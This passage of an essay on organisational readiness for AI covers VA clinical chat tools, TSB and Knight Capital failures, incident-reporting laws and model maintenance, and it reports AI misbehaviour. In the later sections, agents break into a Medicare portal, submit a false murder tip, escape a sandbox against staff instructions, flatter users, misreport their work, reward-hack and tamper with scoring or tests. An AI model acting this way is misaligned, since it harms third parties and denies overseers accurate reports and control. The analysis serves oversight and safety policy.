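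In January 2026 the department's inspector general, an independent watchdog, published an early warning about these tools, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (VA Office of Inspector General, 2026). The inspectors found that the health service's AI work was driven by an informal collaboration between the acting director of the National AI Institute, a three-person office inside the health service, and the department's chief AI officer. Neither office had coordinated with the National Center for Patient Safety when it gave clinicians the tools. The health service also had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI.

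The VA Office of Inspector General published its full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), in June. The department could not say how much clinicians used the tools for patient care, so the inspectors looked at 135 prompts (written instructions to the AI) that staff had shared with one another. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes.

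Federal rules require extra safeguards for any use of AI that a department classes as high-impact. The VA had given that label to its AI scribe, a separate product that listens to an appointment and drafts the note, so the department had to test the scribe before deployment, monitor it, train its users and provide human oversight. It did not give the chat tools the label, so the rules did not require these safeguards for them, although most of the clinical prompts were requests for much the same work.

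The department's AI leaders told the inspectors that using a chat tool was like using a search engine. The inspectors called the comparison flawed, because a search engine finds links to existing pages while a chat tool writes something new. The comparison is reasonable when a doctor asks a general question and reads the answer critically. The difference matters most for notes, because a chat tool can draft the whole note and the doctor then has to notice what is missing from it.

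The inspectors then searched for mentions of AI in the system where staff report medical errors and near misses. They found none, although the system receives about 180,000 reports a year.

The inspectors also documented no injury, only a risk. If many clinicians were using the tools, it is hard to believe that the tools had never contributed to an error worth reporting. In a study by Asgari and colleagues that the inspectors cite, an AI model invented 1.5% of the sentences in its clinical notes, and 44% of the inventions could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. In notes of 20 sentences, that would be about one serious invention in every eight notes. Newer models may do better and clinicians will correct many of the errors, but the reporting system is meant to collect near misses too.

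A more likely explanation is that staff choose the cause of an incident from a list in the reporting system, and AI was not on it. The patient safety centre had asked in 2025 for AI to be added, but the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system, had made no formal decision. A safety manager might therefore record a wrong dose as a medication error without mentioning that an AI tool had written the note. Nobody could find such cases later either, because the department did not label AI-written text in patients' records.

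The department had reasons for its approach. White House guidance told agencies to remove bureaucratic obstacles to AI, and one VA leader described the aim as pushing risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level". Clinicians know their patients, and requiring a central office to approve every use would have kept a helpful tool from many clinicians. According to FedScoop's *Charles Worthington, top VA tech and AI official, departs agency*, Worthington, then the chief AI officer, told Congress in 2025 that users of VA GPT reported saving more than two hours a week. After the January warning, an official told Nextgov/FCW that clinicians use AI only to support their work and that staff always make care decisions (*VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*).

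That answer makes each clinician the main safeguard. But the clinicians were given general training and tips, not prompts that had been tested for errors. The inspector general, Cheryl Mason, said they were "kind of on their own" when deciding how to report a problem (WMAR-2 News' *As VA expands AI in health care, OIG raises concerns* (2026)). These are the conditions for a moral crumple zone. The inspectors, by contrast, used prompts that colleagues had reviewed when they went through their own interview transcripts with Copilot Chat, and they checked the output against the originals.

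The department planned to expand the scribe gradually after successful pilots, despite its stricter treatment, as Robles (2026) reports in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots*. A spokesperson said in Military Times' *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (2026) that the department continuously monitors its deployed high-impact systems and discontinues any that cannot comply with the rules. This assurance doesn't cover the chat tools, because they are not labelled high-impact.

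The inspectors asked the health service to define which clinical uses of the tools are allowed, to consider extending the scribe's safeguards to those tools, and to add AI to its patient safety programmes. John Bartrum, who ran the service, agreed to the first in principle and the other two in full, with a target of April 2027 for all three. The patient safety centre now has a seat on a committee that assesses AI, and it plans to add an AI category to the reporting system. The VA Office of Inspector General still listed all three recommendations as open in July 2026.

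By then Worthington had left, and Bartrum resigned the same month, according to FedScoop's *VA health secretary quits less than a year into tenure* (2026). Neither gave the review as a reason. The two people best placed to explain the rollout and keep the promises about it no longer work there. This is a good reason to attach accountability to a post, so that a successor inherits the duty to answer.

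### TSB's move to a new banking system

British banking offers an example of accountability at the top of an organisation. In April 2018 TSB Bank moved its customers from computer systems it rented from its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform built by a sister company, SABIS. The data arrived safely, but the platform did not work properly. Many customers could not get into their accounts, and some saw details of other people's accounts.

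The law firm Slaughter and May, which reviewed the failure for TSB's board, criticised managers for deciding when they wanted to finish and then fitting the work into the time available. After missing the first date, the managers announced a new one before they had established how long the remaining work would take.

SABIS assured TSB that it was ready. SABIS depended on many other suppliers, and some of their statements described work they had not yet finished but expected to complete before launch. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, did not do enough to check the basis for the assurances, and the board relied on his view. Two regulators later fined the bank, and one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, also fined Abarca personally for failing to take reasonable steps to oversee SABIS.

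Abarca's position was very different from that of a clinician with a chat tool. British rules require banks to set out which senior manager answers for which part of the business, so Abarca's duty was clear before anything went wrong. Abarca could also demand evidence from SABIS and advise the board to wait. The regulator's test was whether a person in that job had taken reasonable steps, so an executive who took them could avoid punishment even if the migration failed.

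An executive buying an AI system could also use this test. The developer may truthfully report excellent results from its own evaluations, but the executive still needs to ask whether anyone has run the system on the organisation's own records at the expected volume, and which of the developer's statements are forecasts.

Fining one executive can still make a shared failure look like a personal one. TSB's board also accepted the date and the assurances. The far larger fine on the bank itself partly reduces this risk.

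### Two late disclosures

Accountability depends on somebody finding out that harm has occurred. Suppose staff notice half of an AI tool's serious errors, recognise the AI's part in half of those, and report half of what they recognise. Managers will hear about one error in eight. If managers then train staff to recognise the AI's part in every error they notice, the number of reports will double although the tool is no worse. A manager who treats every report as a failure would wrongly conclude that the training had not worked.

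When an AI agent does harm outside the organisation that runs it, the victim may not know that anything happened. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how long a victim can remain unaware.

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent running without the usual safeguards of the company's public models broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The company said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

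On 18 July, in an automated test run by Anthropic, its Claude Haiku 4.5 model made up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model submitted a form saying that the writer remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms.

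The dates in the table come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026).

| Stage | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police site |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 19 June | 18 July |
| Developer knew | By 12 August (54 days later) | 28 September (72 days later) |
| Developer told the organisation | 10 September (29 days later) | 7 October (9 days later) |

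In both cases, most of the delay came before the developer knew about the incident. The Philadelphia police called the two months it took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable", but Anthropic knew about it for only nine days of that time. A monitor that detected the form when the model sent it would have helped the police much more than a faster reporting procedure.

OpenAI's 29-day delay is harder to defend. The agent had got in through a weakness in the portal, and anyone else who found it could have used it too. OpenAI had reason to take some care, since its security team had found the incident in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs and had to work out what the agent had done. But it could have sent a short warning on the first day and the details later.

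OpenAI's warning also went to the wrong place. The company emailed an address where the public can report security problems to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff first saw the message about 36 hours later, during a daily inbox check, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email. Yet the deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* reports a complaint by Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, that reports need to be timely, complete and sent to the right address, and that OpenAI's was not.

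Neither incident did much direct damage. In Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the Medicare breach "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor. In Philadelphia, a spam filter caught the false tip, so no detective saw it. But Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. If the filter had let it through, they could have followed a false lead in a murder case for 81 days before anyone corrected it.

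### Reporting deadlines and whom they bind

Two US states have set deadlines for reporting AI safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It applies to frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days.

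If the deadlines are counted from the day the developer knew, OpenAI's 29 days would have missed both, and Anthropic's nine would have met California's but missed New York's. But probably neither company would have had to report at all. California's definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, and neither a false tip in a spam folder nor a breach that exposed unpublished statistics fits it well.

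The RAISE Act and SB 53 leave other gaps. The deadline starts only when the developer learns of the incident, so neither law would have shortened the 54 or the 72 days. The reports go to the state government, so the deadline doesn't determine when the victim finds out. Neither law binds deploying organisations. If a hospital's staff copy a dangerous AI error into a patient's record, the hospital has no duty to report it under either law, though health rules may apply.

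The Trump administration has tried to close one of these gaps. It said it was now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties, on the same day that Anthropic published its report on the police tip and similar cases, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The requirement would cover a victim such as the Philadelphia police.

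Australia requires firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, but a company can choose whether to disclose a break-in by its own AI agent, as TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) explains. The government wants a regulator that can penalise developers for not notifying it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, but has not yet set a deadline.

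A company that has to report an incident within hours will get some facts wrong, so Charlton's demand for reports that are both timely and complete is hard to meet in one message. A law could instead require an immediate notice of which system is affected and whom to call, followed by a full account some weeks later.

### Whether penalties discourage reporting

A common objection to holding individuals to account is that people who fear punishment will hide their mistakes. A person who thinks only of their own interest will report an incident if:

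penalty for reporting < chance that someone discovers it anyway × penalty for hiding it

Suppose a clinician has copied an AI tool's error into a record and thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone will find out how it got there. If reporting the error costs a week's pay, the penalty for hiding it must exceed ten weeks' pay for reporting to be cheaper. If reporting costs nothing, even a small penalty for hiding the error is enough. Many people report mistakes because they care about their patients, so this calculation exaggerates how much they hide, but it shows why punishment works badly where discovery is unlikely.

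Veterans Affairs is unlikely to discover AI's role in an error because nobody there labels AI-written text. The department's plan for April 2027 includes penalties for staff who use the chat tools inappropriately. Some penalties may be justified, for example for a doctor who signs AI-written notes without reading them. But if penalties begin before clinicians trust the new reporting category, clinicians will have a reason to report a wrong dose without mentioning the AI. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommend voluntary reports that do not identify the people involved.

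Companies face the same incentive, and they can also choose how hard to look for incidents. No one outside OpenAI had noticed that an agent was behind the Medicare breach, and the company discovered this only by searching its own old records. Australian officials are considering a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. A company that expected prosecution for whatever it found might search less. That would be less likely if courts counted a thorough search as a reasonable step and the law also required developers to monitor their agents.

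The Australian review recommended mandatory incident reporting within a fixed time, and HeadTopics says that companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report intrusions by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Their support is some evidence that the duty is workable, though companies that already disclose incidents would also benefit from a rule that made their rivals do the same.

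It is unclear how strong the objection is in practice. Both companies disclosed their incidents when they were unlikely to be punished, which fits the idea that lenient treatment encourages openness. But nobody can count the incidents that companies did not disclose under the same lenient treatment.

The objection is also weaker against some penalties than others. The regulator fined Abarca for inadequate preparation, which a manager can't hide by staying quiet, because millions of customers notice when a bank stops working. That kind of fine gives executives a reason to ask for more tests, whereas a fine for each reported error would make them want fewer reports.

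Protecting people from punishment when they report mistakes doesn't have to remove other forms of accountability. A hospital can promise not to discipline a doctor who promptly reports an honest mistake with an AI tool, and still compensate the patient and require the executive who approved the tool to explain publicly what went wrong. The protection should not cover someone who acted recklessly or hid an earlier case, and an organisation that keeps reporting the same fault without fixing it should lose it.

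## Maintenance of a system that keeps changing

An executive accountable for an AI tool has to answer for the version staff are using today, which may not be the version anyone tested. Maintenance is the work that keeps the difference between the two versions small. The list shows the four parts of maintenance for a clinic that uses an AI model to draft letters to patients.

- Monitoring means watching how the system behaves in use. The clinic counts how often doctors correct a draft and finds out why when the number rises.
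- Updating means changing the system on purpose. The clinic moves to a newer model, or rewrites the instructions that the model receives with every request.
- Retesting means repeating the launch tests after a change, whoever made it. The clinic runs the new model on 300 old cases and compares the letters with the earlier ones.
- Rollback means returning to an earlier version that worked. The clinic switches back to last month's model and instructions.

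A clinic that monitors the letters its AI system writes can see when an update has made them worse. If it has not kept an earlier version of the system, it then has to accept bad letters or stop using the AI. Its doctors could write the letters themselves if they still have the time and the skill.

### Changes that nobody in the organisation made

Suppliers have long changed cloud software without asking their customers, but customers often notice because a button moves or a feature appears. A new AI model can produce different answers to the same question while the interface looks the same.

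Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models to businesses through its cloud, retired two versions of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026. It automatically moved customers on its standard regional service to GPT-5.1, a newer-generation model. Microsoft had not offered GPT-5.1 on that service before, so customers who wanted to test it first had to use another one, such as its global service. A hospital that must keep its records in one region might have had to test with invented patient records. Customers can turn off automatic upgrades, but then their system stops working when the old model is retired.

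Some suppliers now give less notice before retiring a model. In late 2024, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* set a minimum of six months for most public models. The current *Model deprecations* sets 60 days. OpenAI promises at least six months for its main models and three for specialised ones, but may withdraw a preview model with two weeks' notice. In October 2026, however, it gave software developers three months to stop using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It also scheduled its model-testing tool to close on 30 November, so customers who retested there had to move their tests too.

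Notice was even shorter in ChatGPT itself. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o 15 days later, on 13 February. It said business customers could keep using the model in their own customised versions of the chatbot until 3 April.

An AI system can also change through use, because some agents keep notes from one session and reuse them in later ones. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that a temporary mistake can become permanent when an agent saves it in a note and later treats that note as fact. They report no new data, so their paper cannot show how often this happens. When it does, restoring the previous model will not correct the mistake unless somebody also deletes the note.

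### When models arrive faster than tests

Suppose a new model arrives every 30 days and a full retest takes 21 days. An organisation that adopts each model at once will be using an untested version for most of the time:

share of time on an untested version = days to retest ÷ days between models = 21 ÷ 30 = 70%

An organisation that waits for the results never uses an untested version, but it gets every model 21 days late.

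If a new model arrives every 30 days and a retest takes 45, an organisation that adopts each model at once never uses a tested version, because the next model arrives 15 days before each retest would end. An organisation that waits for the retest, and has one test team that always starts on the newest model available, has to skip every third model. The model it is using will have come out between 45 and 105 days earlier.

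Thirty days is a realistic interval between model releases in 2026. Anthropic appears to set each model's earliest retirement date one year after its launch. If so, its list of these dates implies 12 launch dates between 5 February and 9 November, or about one every 25 days. Few customers use every model, though. Those who followed only Anthropic's Opus models got a new one about every 57 days, so a 21-day retest would take up 37% of the interval instead of 70%. The Pentagon aims to deploy new models within 30 days of their release, so the same retest would take up most of the time available.

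If a new model makes fewer errors than the old one, an organisation that waits three weeks to adopt it has three more weeks of the old model's errors. But the organisation cannot know whether the new model is better for its own work until it has done at least some testing.

### Partial retesting and fixed versions

Testing the most dangerous tasks first can shorten the wait. The clinic might spend three days checking the new model on letters that mention a dose, and use it only for appointment reminders until the other 18 days of tests are finished.

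A smaller test is less likely to reveal a problem. Suppose the old model makes a serious error in 2% of letters and the new one in 4%. In 100 test letters, the clinic should expect about two errors from the old model and four from the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 1,000 letters, it should expect about 20 and 40, a difference that would seldom be due to chance. But at five minutes a letter, one person would need almost 17 working days to read 1,000 letters, assuming 300 attentive minutes a day. Four people could read them in just over four days, so a slow retest is partly a staffing problem.

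Another option is a fixed version, which the supplier promises not to alter. Once a model is generally available, Microsoft does not change its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and normally retires the model 18 months after launch. A clinic on a fixed version could retest once a year instead of once a month. But it would miss up to a year of improvements, and would still have to switch to another model by the retirement date, which Microsoft does not extend.

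US government customers have less time to retest. Microsoft's government cloud typically offers one version of a model at a time, with a 30-day overlap when a new one arrives. A 21-day retest fits into the overlap only if the customer starts promptly. Microsoft promises two weeks' warning before a new version becomes the default. A customer who has chosen automatic upgrades and waits for that warning before testing could use the new version for a week before the results are ready.

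Fixing the model does not prevent changes to the product around it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the company's coding agent in March and April 2026:

- To shorten waiting times, Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning the agent did by default.
- A faulty update made the agent keep discarding its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour.
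- A new instruction told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task required more.

Users complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent and more forgetful. Customers who used the same models through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and its tests did not reproduce the problems. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no sign of harm from the word limit. Anthropic then used a broader set of tests, and one of them showed a 3% drop in performance. A clinic with 100 test letters would probably have missed a drop of that size. By 20 April Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three changes. It now plans to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's instructions, and to release riskier changes gradually.

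### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update caused it to lose more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, describes the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying most of the findings (SEC, 2013).

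The fault was years old. Knight's order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, still contained a function called Power Peg that the company had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares Power Peg had traded and signalled it to stop, but did not retest Power Peg afterwards.

On 3 July 2012 the SEC approved a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which was to start on 1 August. Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part. The code reused a software switch that had once activated Power Peg, and Knight intended to delete Power Peg at the same time.

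From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody else checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

Starting at about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

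When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the switch activated Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete and so kept sending more orders. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit was not linked to any control that could stop the orders, and the monitoring screen did not display the limit.

Technicians tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and the eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

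Removing the new code was a form of rollback, which would often have been sensible. It failed because incoming orders still used the switch in its new meaning when Knight restored the old code. An organisation could make a similar mistake by returning to an old AI model but keeping the instructions and permissions it wrote for the new one. It should rehearse a rollback before launch and restore everything that changed along with the model.

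It is unclear how much the deadline contributed. Knight had a fixed date to meet, but the SEC did not blame haste, and the company had installed the code in stages. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the loss. Such a check would hardly have delayed the launch. Knight had also missed a chance to improve its controls after losing nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data in the live market. It corrected the system involved but did not examine whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

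### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic: its answers were geared towards pleasing users even when this was bad for them, and could reinforce their doubts and anger or encourage impulsive actions. A Reddit user said ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

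OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to training. The company trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score that had kept sycophancy under control.

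Before the launch, the automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the pre-launch tests measured it, so the testers had no figures to support their impression. OpenAI relied on the users' positive reactions and went ahead, which it later called the wrong decision. Those reactions were poor evidence against the testers' doubts, because people tend to give good ratings to a model that flatters them.

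By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. OpenAI did better than Knight because it had a complete earlier version to restore and a partial remedy in the meantime. Even so, some users had the faulty version for about five days.

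OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it, so organisations whose staff used ChatGPT had no warning that they should retest anything. The company has since promised to announce even small updates and state their known limitations. It also said it would test for sycophancy, offer some versions to volunteers first, and block a launch over bad behaviour even when the evidence is hard to quantify.

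OpenAI now publishes safety results for some smaller updates, including one in the GPT-5.6 series in August 2026. On 29 October it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in ChatGPT's free version, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the new version made more factual errors than its predecessor on all six measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on a set of difficult health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100.

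Publishing these results is an improvement on April 2025, but clinic staff who look up medical facts in the free version may have been better off before the update. The update also replaced a version that was only 22 days old, so a 21-day retest begun on the day that version was released would have finished one day before it was replaced.

### Management of change in chemical plants

The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, requires employers to have written procedures for "management of change" in processes that involve highly hazardous chemicals (29 CFR 1910.119, issued in 1992). Employers must consider five matters before they alter a plant's chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures. The table applies these to a new model for the clinic's letters.

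| What the rule covers | What the clinic would write down |
|---|---|
| Technical basis | Why it wants the new model and what the supplier has changed |
| Effect on safety and health | The results of the retest, especially for doses and allergies |
| Operating procedures | The new kinds of error that doctors should look for |
| Time period | When the change starts and how long the old model will remain available |
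| Authorisation | Who can approve or refuse the change |

The employer must also train affected workers before the changed process starts, and update its written procedures and safety information. If the change alters the safety information, the plant needs a further safety review before start-up.

The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that meets the design specification. A plant can therefore replace a worn valve with an equivalent one without going through the whole procedure. Nobody can show that a new AI model meets the old one's specification, even if it has a familiar name and the same interface, because nobody can fully specify how the old model responded to every request. A security patch that leaves the model's answers unchanged is much closer to a replacement in kind.

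The procedure depends on the employer controlling when the change happens. ChatGPT's users could not refuse the April update the way a plant manager can refuse a new valve. An organisation can manage such changes properly only if it uses a fixed version or has a contract that guarantees enough notice to test them.

A full review of every model could also become a formality if models arrive every 25 days. The clinic could use a short form for minor changes and keep the full review for new models. However, it may not be obvious which changes are minor. For example, Anthropic's 100-word limit was only an added instruction, but it made Claude Code worse.

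The law firm Fisher Phillips, citing a 2009 OSHA memorandum, says staffing changes and budget revisions may also need a review. If the clinic followed the same principle, it would have to assess the safety effects before cutting the team that monitors its letters.

### Why maintenance loses its money first

Managers get credit for launching on schedule. The maintenance budget starts after the launch, and good maintenance mostly results in nothing going wrong. A project manager who runs short of money can therefore cut maintenance without endangering the launch.

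Suppose a team has funding for 12 months and plans to spend eight months preparing the system and four maintaining it. If the launch slips by two months and nobody provides more money, preparation overruns by a quarter, but maintenance loses half its funding. A four-month delay would leave no money for maintenance.

The first skipped retests will often appear harmless. If one update in ten causes a serious fault, a manager who skips five retests has a 59% chance of avoiding one. The manager may then treat this record as a reason to skip the next retest, much as NASA's managers used earlier safe shuttle flights to justify accepting foam losses.

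There is little direct evidence on how often AI projects cut maintenance first. Legara and colleagues warn of systems that work in a pilot but that nobody can maintain or retrain once the initial support ends. They offer this as an illustration and did not measure budgets.

Spending little on maintenance can be reasonable for a short trial, as long as the organisation switches the system off at the end. That doesn't always happen. US Transportation Command, for example, kept many of the tools it had built in a hurry for the Iran war.

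An organisation can protect maintenance by funding it from a separate budget that the launch team cannot spend. It could also wait six months before judging whether a launch succeeded, by which time the system's model will probably have changed at least once. Managers would then have a reason to keep the test cases and a working earlier version, even if this meant launching later or to fewer people.

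## Readiness inside the companies that build frontier AI

The company that builds an AI model is usually the first organisation to deploy it. Before customers can use a new model, the developer's staff use it to write code and do research, often with access to company systems. The developer therefore needs the same staffing, training, role clarity, accountability and maintenance as a hospital or ministry that deploys AI. It also needs them sooner, and it knows less about the model's faults because no other organisation has used it yet.

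In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before each move to the next:

- Research: staff train and test the model in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments.
- Internal deployment: employees use the model for practical work.
- External deployment: the model becomes available to customers and the public.

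According to ITHome's summary of the policy, staff can give a model access to the open internet and to the company's messages, code and internal infrastructure during internal deployment. This is more access than most customers would give a new product in its first week.

### Failures that the tests had missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes what happened when some of the company's staff used a model that can work alone for very long periods. In one case, the model was competing on a public benchmark for training a small language model. Staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public post on GitHub, where programmers share code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to make the post. Earlier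 models had given up at the same obstacle.

OpenAI soon closed the post, but other competitors had already seen the method and used it. The company's existing tests had not captured this kind of failure. It withdrew the model from staff, wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can pause the session, before restoring limited access.

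When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. One missed command would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out. It is unclear whether OpenAI rated that command's severity by its actual or potential effects.

Formal rules cover the internal use of models less fully than their release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has deployed externally, but to internal models only in some cases.

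Anthropic's use of its own agents had also outgrown its controls. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company decided in early April 2026 that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic could make this change quickly because it had that many engineers to move, which most deploying organisations don't.

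### How much time testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, to check the safety of its most powerful models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. OpenAI replied that it still prioritised safety, using automated tools and tests of "near final" versions.

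Automation can speed up testing, since software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, but it saves less time when the model is slow to finish each task. Suppose a model works on a task for five days, and fixing the problems found takes two more. Six months allows about 26 rounds of testing and repair, and a week allows one. Running a thousand copies at once produces more results per round, but a developer with only a week still has no time to check whether its repairs worked. Testing a near-final version also leaves the effects of the last changes unknown.

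Releases have since sped up further. In autumn 2026 OpenAI was preparing GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called this release cycle too fast in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Internal tests still found problems in that time, and OpenAI scrapped the release. GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it more often went ahead without asking the user's permission.

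Outside assessors depend on the developer for time and access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Developers who allow closer access usually do so under individual contracts whose terms are seldom public. They can substantially influence when the test happens, what it covers and what the testers publish. When a report lists no problems, readers therefore may not know whether the testers had enough time to find any.

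Safer testing also takes longer to set up. Since the summer of 2026, Anthropic has asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to have the model attack the sandbox first, at length if possible, and to check that each task can be solved. If these steps take two days of a tester's week, they use more than a quarter of the available time before the first result.

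More time would not solve every problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. In a recent OpenAI study, the models that most often reasoned about what was expected of them in a test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect better behaviour under observation. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

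A developer in a hurry can also weaken a test by letting the new model help repair it. If a test of hacking skills keeps crashing on the night before a release decision, an engineer might ask the new model to fix it. The model might stop the crashes by skipping the hardest tasks. Its lower score would then make it look less dangerous than it is, and the engineer would see only that the test now ran. This could happen by mistake. Anthropic's April 2026 analysis of Claude Mythos Preview considers a worse possibility, that a model with wide access inside a company might tamper with its systems, for example by altering the results of safety research. An engineer could reduce both risks by using an older model for the repair and having a colleague read the change, but either step would use some of the little time available.

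### Training tasks that arrived faster than reviews

Much of a modern model's training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. Anthropic calls each task and its surroundings an environment. If a model can get a high score by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, training will teach it to cheat.

In February 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to raise a score meant to reward honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier version.

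By spring, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. Automated tools flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to rule on each one, and staff could not remove or repair faulty ones as fast as new faults appeared. This was a staffing problem as much as a technical one. In April the company stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using and reinstated those only after repairing them. Even after the rebuild, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so some faulty environments stayed in use for longer.

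To find out how much such faults matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's released models, and the same model before this training, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that bad training tasks can cause serious misbehaviour, but not how much harm a mixture with 10% faulty tasks would do, because all 80 environments had the fault.

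In its spring repairs, Anthropic concentrated on training and on its staff's use of agents, and overlooked testing. It generally reviewed only a sample of its test records, after the tests had finished. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had got into real computer systems on three occasions during tests. The models had been told that they had no internet connection, but an outside company's test environment had one by mistake. Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on one layer of defence where it needed several.

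### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

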